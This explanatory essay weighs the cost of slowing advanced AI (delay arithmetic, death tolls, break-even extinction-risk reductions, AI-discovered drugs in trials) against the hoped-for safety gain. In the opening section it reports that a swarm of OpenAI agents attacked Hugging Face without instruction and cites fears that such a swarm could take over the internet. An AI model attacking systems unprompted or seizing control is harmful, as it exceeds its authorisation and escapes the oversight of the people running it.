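# The cost of delaying the benefits of advanced AI by several years

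## What a delay means and how its cost is counted

Slowing the development of artificial intelligence has an opportunity cost, which is the benefit given up by choosing one course over another. If AI would cure diseases, speed up science or make people richer, each year of delay is a year without those gains. The largest hoped-for gains would come from advanced AI, which matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, and from superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Supporters of a slowdown accept losing some of these benefits to lower existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People disagree about how much benefit would be lost and how large a reduction in risk would justify it.

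The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did so because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company, limits on the rate of progress that companies in democratic countries set together, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Training and technical progress would continue. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, to be used for research on alignment, the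 problem of making AI systems act as their makers intend. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then.

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he recalls that his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. By his own forecast, an extra year or two would add considerably to the wait for cures.

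Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed some form of slowdown, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) defends a slower pace as the rational response to risks that are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Other critics responded that delay also harms people. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026), an opinion piece, warns of late diagnoses and missed medical insights. WKAR reports that four consumers have sued, alleging that the leading companies illegally agreed to slow AI down and that this will hold back improvements to subscriptions people pay for.

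On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made his proposals more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation and calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". One principle is a speed limit on the use of AI to build stronger AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a markedly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself would begin with 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds that offer grossly inadequate and wants development to stop. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, warns instead that fear of AI that improves AI could lead to policies that ban progress in fields such as biomedicine and ignore the cost to economic growth.

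### Slowdown, pause and delay

People in this debate often use "slowdown", "pause" and "delay" interchangeably. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) improve. A pause is a slowdown that stops improvement entirely for a set time. A delay is the number of years later that a given AI capability arrives as a result of either. The cost depends on the delay, which can differ greatly from the length of the pause.

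If a capability is two years away at the present speed and developers cut their speed by a third, it will take three years to arrive, a delay of one year. Cutting the speed by half would delay it by two years. Even at half speed, progress could be as fast as it was in the recent past. Hyperdimensional reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Halving the newer rate would return Anthropic to roughly the earlier one.

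Pausing one part of AI development may cause hardly any delay. Anthropic committed to delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training an AI system, by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues during the pause. He suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

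A pause at one company does not delay the world by the same amount, because its rivals carry on and may reach the same capability almost on schedule. Opponents of a slowdown often argue both that China would overtake the United States and that patients would lose years of medical progress. These can both be partly true, but the sooner China develops the delayed capability, the less time patients worldwide lose, provided the benefits cross borders. The loss of American power and security would remain, and needs to be counted separately.

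Some rules don't set the length of a delay in advance. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes safety checkpoints, under which a company whose model reaches a dangerous capability must show that it can control the model before making it stronger. The delay lasts as long as the company needs to show this, which could be almost no time or several years.

### What each kind of restriction postpones

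Four policies tend to run together in the public argument, and their costs differ in kind.

A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up the benefits every year it remained in force, rather than postpone them. The closest legislative example is narrower. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow gains from weaker systems. A later legislature can also repeal a ban, so one intended to be permanent may turn out to be a delay of unknown length.

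Delaying advanced AI postpones its benefits without cancelling them. Amodei proposes this kind of delay, and the arithmetic below works best for it.

A pause on new training postpones the next generation of models and whatever only that generation could do. As 80,000 Hours point out, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and the public could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while businesses and researchers found new uses for them. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed negotiating a stricter freeze with China, which would halt both the training and the release of new models until the two governments can ensure that AI will not overtake human control. A freeze on release would also withhold models that developers have already finished, so it would start delaying some benefits immediately.

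Restricting the use of existing models takes away benefits that people have now. The loss starts on the first day, and estimating it requires no forecast of future inventions. Much of the medical case against a slowdown is about restricting existing models. Townhall cites software that flags nodules on lung scans, sepsis warnings, and 1,614 medical devices with AI that the US regulator had authorised by June 2026. None of these would disappear if frontier training slowed, and the piece criticises politicians for lumping all AI together. Its better example is an OpenAI case study of a general-purpose frontier model used in antibiotic discovery. A slowdown could postpone a stronger tool for that research, though the present one would remain.

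Amodei's waiting period only restricts using a model to improve later models. A hospital or laboratory could still use the new model on the day of its release. Almost all of the lost benefit would therefore come from delaying later models.

### Two curves and the area between them

The basic calculation needs only a graph, with calendar years along the bottom and the benefit received in each year up the side. One curve shows the world without a slowdown. It lies at zero until advanced AI arrives and for some time afterwards, while companies run trials, build factories and train staff; then it climbs, and finally it levels off at a plateau of A per year. The other curve shows the world with a delay of d years. It has the same shape and the same height, but the whole of it sits d years further to the right. The area between the two curves is the total loss:

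total loss = d × A

By some late year, when both curves have reached the plateau, the delayed world has received exactly what the undelayed world had received d years earlier. It is short by the undelayed world's last d years of benefit, each worth A.

The total loss from a delay can be much larger than the loss in any single year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent 100,000 deaths a year, and that the number would climb evenly to this level over ten years. A two-year delay would then lead to 200,000 deaths that AI would otherwise have prevented. The annual shortfall would rise to 20,000 over the first two years, stay there for eight, and fall to zero over the last two. Someone who looked only at the first few years would conclude that the delay had done little harm.

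The lag between an AI's launch and its benefits determines when this loss occurs. If a drug takes five years to get from an AI's design to patients, a two-year delay means patients go without it in the sixth and seventh years after the AI's original launch date. If it takes twenty years, they go without it in the twenty-first and twenty-second. The number of people who go without is the same in both cases. Slow clinical trials are therefore a good reason not to expect many cures immediately, but they are not by themselves a reason to think that delay does little harm.

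The identity holds only if the curve eventually levels off. Economic output may keep growing instead, in which case the delayed curve never catches up. At 3 per cent growth a year, an economy two years behind its other path is nearly 6 per cent smaller in every later year, and the total loss has no upper limit unless later losses count for less.

### Where the identity fails

The slowed path may catch up, for example if hospitals and firms spend the waiting time learning to use the models they have and so take up the next ones faster. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) puts it as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". (An accelerationist holds that AI should advance as fast as possible, or nearly so.) If an initial two-year gap narrows evenly to nothing by the time the benefit reaches its plateau, the loss is half of d × A. The gap can also widen. Lifland estimates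 that a 60-to-90-day waiting period, if it covered every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they show that one policy can produce a different d for each capability.

Some of the benefit would have come without advanced AI, since human researchers cure diseases too. The calculation should therefore count only the years by which AI brings a cure forward. If AI would produce a treatment in 2032 and ordinary research would produce it in 2035, a five-year delay of AI would deprive patients of that treatment for three years, because they would have it from 2035 anyway. Large values of A often depend on assuming that ordinary research would achieve little for decades.

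A later launch may also be more likely to go well, which is why people propose a slowdown. Suppose that advanced AI would yield A per year over the next 50 years if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that a launch now has a 90 per cent chance of success. The expected benefit is 45 × A. A two-year delay leaves only 48 years, so the chance of success must rise to 93.75 per cent to give the same expected benefit. This difference of 3.75 percentage points is the break-even risk reduction, the fall in the probability of catastrophe at which the expected gains and losses from a delay of a given length are equal. If failure would also kill people, a smaller reduction is enough. Amodei believes that a year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk. Sceptics can accept the formula but doubt that the extra time would reduce the risk that much.

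Finally, a delay may last much longer than planned. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that cheaper computing and rising investment drive AI forward, and that investment depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period without money or interest, after which restarting would be hard. The loss would then be far larger than the planned d times A. The argument gives less support to the claim that work would never restart, since computing would keep getting cheaper and in time make the work affordable again. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of its two-week waiting period in November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But such a short wait at one company is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a stop of several years.

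### The units of cost

The simplest unit is a death, and counts usually start from the number of people who die worldwide each day. But medicine only postpones death, and a count of deaths leaves out how much life a treatment adds. A treatment that gives a child 70 more years and one that gives a very old patient six more months each count as one death prevented. Life-years measure the difference. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) also weight each year by how good the person's health or life is in it, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 make seven QALYs.

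Economists more often count lost output in money. Townhall cites a US working paper which found that broader use of AI could save roughly $200 billion to $360 billion a year in healthcare. Multiplying that by two years, a delay of the full saving would cost $400 billion to $720 billion. This estimate applies only if a policy holds back the use of AI in hospitals, which a pause on frontier training would not necessarily do.

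The potential benefit of a delay is a reduction in existential risk, measured in percentage points. Estimates of that risk are personal judgements and vary widely. The Week reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, while Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. This conversion puts the harm and benefit of delay in the same unit, but the probability remains just as uncertain.

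The choice of discount rate can also change the result, even when the facts are the same. This rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At 3 per cent, a loss five years away keeps about 86 per cent of its weight and a loss twenty years away about 55 per cent, so discounting makes a delay's losses count for less when they come after a long lag.

The case for a delay also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter. Extinction is then bad mainly because those people would lose their remaining years, and a long delay is hard to justify if many of them die because of it. On an impersonal view, possible future people and their welfare count as well. Extinction would then prevent every later generation from existing, so a very small reduction in its probability could outweigh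 decades of delay.

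## Death tolls per year of delay

Accelerationists and advocates of a slowdown both cite the number of people who die each day. Both think advanced AI might save many of them, but they disagree about what conclusion to draw from this.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He believes AI could prevent deaths from scores of common causes, including car crashes and pandemics, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented had it existed "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) interpreted this as an attack on any pause in AI development, and noted that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen.

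Andreessen's passage gives no number of deaths and does not mention people AI might kill. Fortune (2023) noted the second omission and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. A pause on general-purpose models could still slow medicine unintentionally, as the earlier antibiotic example suggests. Calling these deaths "murder" also assumes that failing to save people is equivalent to killing them, which is a separate ethical question.

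In *The Costs of Caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. She was answering a critic of a proposed moratorium, who had said that people with terminal illnesses cannot wait until Christmas. Today's tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers might gain hundreds of millions of superhuman AI colleagues, she wrote, so a cure for cancer that she might otherwise have expected in 2200 could come within years of such AI. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still favoured a slower pace because she judged the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe too high.

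The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the toll at 170,000 deaths a day in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), to show that a world without superintelligence is not safe either. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He answers the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone dies with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Häggström, who opposes racing ahead, accepts that one should weigh the pros and cons, and identifies the daily death toll as one of the reasons for Bostrom's conclusion. The toll does show that waiting does harm, but how much depends on how many of these deaths AI would avert.

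### What people die of, and at what age

Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of a world population of 8.3 billion. Piper's figure comes to about 55 million a year.

WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) gives 61 million deaths for 2023, or 167,000 a day. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study, gives 60.1 million for the same year. INED's *All countries* uses United Nations projections, which are slightly higher, at 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people, or about 64 million a year at the present population. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* gives 7.64 per 1,000 for 2024. Bostrom's number is therefore about right and Piper's is roughly a tenth too low, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty about what AI could do.

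According to WHO's latest estimates, reported in *Public health round-up*, noncommunicable diseases accounted for 74 per cent of deaths in 2023, up from 58 per cent in 2000. WHO attributes 9.5 million deaths to ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, and 6.8 million to stroke. Dementia killed 2.1 million people, diabetes 2.0 million and lung cancer 1.8 million. Infections still matter far more in low-income countries, where malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and diarrhoeal diseases all remain among the ten leading causes of death.

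The average age at death in 2023 was 63.4 years, as Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. It was far higher in rich regions and far lower in sub-Saharan Africa. Some 4.67 million of those who died, about 8 per cent, were children under five. The United Nations expects the yearly number of deaths to grow, and expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or over by the late 2050s, compared with 17 per cent in 1995. If AI's medical benefits arrive decades from now, each year of delay will coincide with more deaths than today, but a larger share of the people dying will be very old.

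### From 62 million deaths to the number AI would avert

Multiplying 62 million by the length of a delay assumes that AI would otherwise abolish death. Even in his hopeful scenario, Bostrom supposes only that rejuvenation medicine would lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. He considers this conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. In a population of 8.3 billion, that risk would still mean nearly 6 million deaths a year, so AI would avert about 56 million. Averting that many would require a treatment that reverses ageing and reaches practically everyone.

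If AI instead produced better treatments for particular diseases, the death toll per year of delay would be much lower. Eliminating deaths from dementia, diabetes and lung cancer would save about 6 million lives a year. Adding ischaemic heart disease and stroke would raise the total to about 22 million, without subtracting patients who would soon die of other illnesses.

Existing medicine could avert some of these deaths. In high-income countries, deaths from ischaemic heart disease fell by 18 per cent between 2000 and 2023 and deaths from stroke by 26 per cent, even though the population aged. In lower-middle-income countries, deaths from both roughly doubled. Population growth, ageing and unequal access to care each explain part of that rise. According to WHO's *Noncommunicable diseases* (2023), 86 per cent of deaths from noncommunicable diseases before age 70 occur in low- and middle-income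 countries.

Patients who die because they cannot get an old, cheap drug do not need a new one from AI, and a new drug might not reach them either if it depended on the same clinics and budgets. But AI might prevent some of these deaths by making drugs cheaper to manufacture, planning their distribution better or raising incomes enough for people to afford care. The death toll of a delay should include the deaths that these improvements would have prevented, but not every death that better access to medicine could prevent.

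Treatments also take time to develop and deliver. Scientists designed the first Covid vaccines very quickly, but trials, manufacture and distribution took much longer. The length of such a lag has to be estimated from clinical evidence. As the earlier calculation showed, the lag shifts the loss from a delay onto people who fall ill later, without making it smaller. Patients with only months to live would die before a cure arrived even if AI development went ahead at full speed. Public appeals that cite today's dying patients are therefore usually citing the wrong people, though future patients matter no less.

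Medicine postpones deaths. Someone who survives a heart attack at 70 may die of dementia at 85. In high-income countries, deaths from dementia nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2023 as heart disease and stroke killed fewer people. A promise that AI will avert 20 million deaths a year means that 20 million people each year will die later than they otherwise would. The world would not record 20 million fewer deaths in every future year, because the people saved would still die eventually.

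For a rough estimate, suppose that existing medicine could prevent 12 million of the 62 million deaths each year if it reached everyone, and that AI would not improve access. That leaves 50 million. If AI eventually led to treatments that postponed 40 per cent of those deaths, it would postpone 20 million a year. A three-year delay would then result in 60 million deaths that AI could have postponed, rather than the 186 million obtained by multiplying the headline figure by three.

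Both inputs are guesses, and the 40 per cent matters more. At 10 per cent, the same delay would lead to 15 million deaths, and at 70 per cent it would lead to 105 million. The middle figure of 60 million is lower than the headline number, but it is still about as many people as now die worldwide in a year.

### The break-even when every death counts equally

The cost of delay can now be set against the risk of extinction. Let N be the number of people alive, D the number of deaths AI would avert each year, and d the length of the delay in years. The delay costs d × D deaths. If it lowers the probability of extinction by Δp, it prevents an expected Δp × N deaths. The two are equal when

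Δp = d × D / N

With the headline figure of 62 million deaths a year and a population of 8.3 billion, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. With the example's 20 million deaths a year, the break-even reduction is about 0.24 points. For a three-year delay, the break-even reductions are about 2.2 and 0.72 points, respectively.

The death toll rises in proportion to the length of the delay, but the gain in safety probably does not. If the first year of extra research uncovers the problems that are easiest to fix, it could lower the risk by one percentage point, and the fifth year by only a tenth of a point. At 20 million deaths per year of delay, the first year would be justified but the fifth would not, so an argument for a short delay may not support a long one.

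The calculation also leaves out dangers that AI could remove. Bostrom points out that a successful superintelligence might help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If such dangers carried a 0.1 per cent annual chance of extinction that AI would eliminate, every year of delay would add 0.1 percentage points of risk. The break-even in the example would rise from 0.24 to about 0.34 points. A delay that let a less careful developer reach superintelligence first would have a similar effect, and could increase the total risk.

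On the other side, the formula takes a person-affecting view, and counting future generations as well would lower the break-even enormously.

### If superintelligence would kill the patients too

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on superintelligence, argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that delay does not sacrifice patients, because "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". They grant that delay would otherwise cause deaths. If a rogue AI kills a cancer patient next year, the patient gains nothing from the cure that AI could have discovered.

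Their reply is correct in every case where AI would cause extinction, so its force depends on how likely that is. Call the probability p if developers go ahead without delay. The patients whom a delay would deprive of a cure would have survived to receive it only with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of delay is therefore lower than the simple formula implies, and the break-even becomes approximately

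Δp = (1 − p) × d × D / N

The table applies this to a one-year delay.

| Probability of extinction without delay | Break-even at 62 million deaths a year | Break-even at 20 million deaths a year | Share of the risk the delay must remove, at 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 points | 0.24 points | 24% |
| 10% | 0.67 points | 0.22 points | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.37 points | 0.12 points | 0.24% |
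| 99% | 0.0075 points | 0.0024 points | 0.0024% |

At a 1 per cent risk, the reply barely changes the break-even, because 99 out of 100 patients would have lived to benefit. At a 10 per cent risk, it lowers the break-even by only a tenth. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. On that assumption, patients would lose almost nothing from delay, because very few would have lived to benefit.

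The probability also matters because a delay can only remove risk that exists, as the last column shows. To break even, a one-year delay must eliminate about 1/45 of the risk for someone who puts it at 10 per cent, but nearly a quarter for someone who puts it at 1 per cent, which is a lot to expect from one year of research. If the risk is below about 0.24 per cent, a one-year delay cannot break even in the example, even if it removes the risk entirely. With the headline figure, that limit is about 0.75 per cent.

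A high risk is not enough to justify delay either. If the chance of disaster is 99 per cent now and will still be 99 per cent after a year of waiting, delay takes a small chance of survival away from some patients and benefits nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to claim that humanity could use the time to get alignment right, and they do. They see the choice as one between rushing ahead and taking that time, and they would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds.

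They argue that sick and dying people themselves would have a better chance of survival if humanity stopped trying to build superintelligence. Biomedical research would continue, they say, and narrow AI systems could speed it up. They also recommend brain preservation, which would store people after death until medicine could revive them.

The same arithmetic can test this claim. Suppose superintelligence would certainly cure a patient in time unless it killed everyone. The patient's chance of survival is then 1 − p, where p is the risk of extinction. If that risk is 99 per cent, the alternatives need to offer more than a 1 per cent chance, which is at least conceivable. If it is 10 per cent, they need to offer more than 90 per cent, which they do not for most dying patients. If the AI's cure would probably come too late, a smaller chance would be enough. Brain preservation is the hardest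 alternative to assess because nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so any estimate of its chance of success is a guess.

Yudkowsky and Soares direct their charge of "madness" at people who accept that a rogue superintelligence would probably kill everyone and want to take the gamble anyway. They concede that people who don't believe it would kill everyone are in a different position. Most of the disagreement with Andreessen is therefore about the probability of catastrophe, which cannot be estimated from a death count.

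### Counting years of life

Counting life-years instead of deaths changes the break-even point. Naghavi and colleagues calculate years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by a standard remaining life expectancy for that age.

The same method can compare delay with extinction. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at about 40 years, by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73. Extinction would therefore cost the present population about 332 billion years of life. If a typical patient saved by AI gains L years, the simple break-even becomes

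Δp = (d × D / N) × (L / 40)

If the 20 million patients in the example are mostly old and would gain 10 years each, they lose a total of 200 million years of life to a one-year delay, and the break-even falls from 0.24 to 0.06 percentage points. With the headline figure, it falls from 0.75 to about 0.19 points. If the average gain were 20 years, the break-even in the example would be 0.12 points.

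The result depends on which patients AI would save. A child who gains 70 years counts for as much as seven old patients who gain 10 years each, so delay loses considerably more years of life if AI would prevent the deaths of children. But many young children die of infections and birth complications that doctors in rich countries already know how to prevent or treat. New discoveries are needed more for diseases such as dementia, which mostly affect old people. If AI mainly discovers treatments, a low value of L is therefore more plausible than the global average age at death might suggest.

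Medicine that reversed ageing would overturn this conclusion. Bostrom calculates that people with the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Anyone who died during the delay, whether aged 20 or 80, would then lose about that many years, and so would anyone killed by extinction. Comparing years of life lost would therefore give about the same ratio as counting deaths. With 56 million deaths averted a year, a one-year delay would again need to lower the risk of extinction by almost 0.7 percentage points, about eleven times as much as in the example with 10 extra years.

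A modest treatment could be far more valuable if rejuvenation were on its way. A drug that gave a patient 10 more years might keep them alive until rejuvenation arrived. Delaying both could deprive the patient of centuries of life, although a trial of the drug would have shown a gain of only 10 years.

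## Trials and discoveries in medicine and science

How many deaths AI could avert depends on how quickly it could produce new treatments. The best-known optimistic forecast is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which predicts that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress by human biologists into 5 to 10. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct experiments in real laboratories. Amodei expects such AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to 150. He admits that he has no rigorous method for making these predictions.

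If he is right, medicine would advance at about ten times its usual pace with advanced AI, so a one-year delay could leave it as much as ten ordinary years behind where it would otherwise be. Ordinary research would not soon make up the difference, since it would need most of a century to make the same discoveries.

### How far intelligence can speed up biology

Amodei borrows a question from economics and asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. Extra intelligence does not make cells or animals grow faster. Good data are often missing, the body is hard to predict, and the law limits what researchers may do to patients. He accepts these limits but thinks AI would find ways around many of them over time.

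Amodei's main argument starts from his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and mRNA vaccines are examples. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei concludes that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold, but he doubts it could rise a hundredfold because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

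The history he cites shows that talent matters, but not that ten times as much talent would produce ten times as many discoveries, since the easiest discoveries might come first. His cancer forecast would also require more than speeding up the present trend. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year. Fifty years at that pace would cut them by 64 per cent and a hundred years by 87 per cent, both short of the 95 per cent he thinks possible.

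Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, shares Amodei's hopes but argues that many bottlenecks in biology are physical. An AI scientist would face the same delays and costs as a human one. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Ordering the DNA for a single human protein costs several hundred dollars, and the price of making DNA has stopped falling since 2020.

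Gaps in scientific knowledge are harder to fix with money. Biologists cannot reliably predict whether a gene from a common plant will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, and they don't know what hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes do. Many hope to build a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to replace laboratory experiments, but McCarty points out that this first requires better measurements of real cells. He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily residue in a dish.

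Amodei would reply that sceptics imagine AI as a tool for analysing data, whereas he means a virtual biologist who also designs experiments and invents better instruments. Such a biologist could collect the missing data, but this only partly answers the complaint about speed. McCarty himself thinks that faster-growing microbes and cheaper DNA could remove some of the waiting. The two men disagree more about what has to happen first than about whether biology can accelerate.

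McCarty leaves clinical trials aside. Amodei thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. A drug with a large effect would take less time to test. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months. Amodei considers a delay of about a year per drug compatible with his forecast.

Covid vaccines could be tested unusually quickly because people caught the virus fast enough for investigators to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups within months. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so investigators testing a drug to prevent it must wait until enough people who did not take the drug fall ill. Amodei hopes to avoid such waits with better animal and cell models, and with biomarkers, which are measurable signs in the body that change long before the disease or death they predict. But investigators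 must first show that a change in the biomarker leads to better health, which may itself take years.

Manufacturing can add to the delay. An existing factory may be able to make a new pill, but a treatment that reprogrammes a patient's own immune cells needs skilled staff and special facilities for each patient. Amodei says new medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them. Millions of people die each year for lack of old, cheap drugs, which is evidence that this isn't true outside rich countries.

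### AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

A drug has to pass three phases of trials, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* describes using guidance from the FDA, the US regulator. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70 per cent of drugs move on. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and about 33 per cent move on. Phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25 to 30 per cent move on.

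The main evidence on how AI-discovered drugs fare comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which examined the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that these companies had put 75 such drugs into trials since 2015, and that 67 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in phases 1 and 2. According to IntuitionLabs, a commercial vendor, those 67 were about 1 per cent of the 6,147 drugs then in clinical development.

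According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drug candidates that had finished phase 1 trials succeeded. That is 87.5 per cent, against a historical range of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, which is about normal for the industry.

These samples are very small, so the true rates are uncertain. Standard confidence intervals run from roughly 68 to 97 per cent for phase 1 and from 12 to 74 per cent for phase 2. AI's lead in phase 1 is also much smaller when compared with the FDA's figure of 70 per cent. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies reported many of the results themselves, and that some called a drug "AI-discovered" when they had used AI for only one step.

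If the pattern is real, one explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules but has not yet made it easier to choose the right biological target, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. Another explanation is that the companies chose safer projects. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most of the programmes dealt with well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

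Even if AI caused all of the improvement in phase 1 success rates, the effect on approvals is modest. At the FDA's typical rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through phase 3. Raising the phase 1 rate from 70 to 87.5 per cent increases this to about 8. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would increase it to nearly 13, so better predictions of which drugs will work in patients would help much more.

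Several well-known candidates have failed. Bilodeau (2026) recounts in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that it would not work well. Such failures are ordinary in drug development, and they are consistent with a phase 2 success rate no better than average.

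By October 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda, the company developing it, announced that about 70 per cent of patients who took it in phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Zasocitinib's status as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do.

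### One drug in full: rentosertib

Rentosertib has a stronger claim to being called an AI-discovered drug. It is being tested as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and that existing drugs can slow but not reverse. In *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the biotech company Insilico Medicine says it used one AI system, PandaOmics, to identify the protein TNIK as a target and another, Chemistry42, to design a molecule that blocks it. The lead investigator of the drug's latest trial says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

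The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China and compared the drug with a placebo over 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and patients tolerated the drug well. The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully exhale after a full breath. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Higher doses worked better, which makes it more likely that the drug caused the improvement.

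A difference of nearly 120 millilitres is encouraging in a disease where patients normally decline. But the 71 patients were divided among a placebo and several doses, so a few unusual patients could shift a group's average considerably. Twelve weeks is also too short to tell whether the gain lasts.

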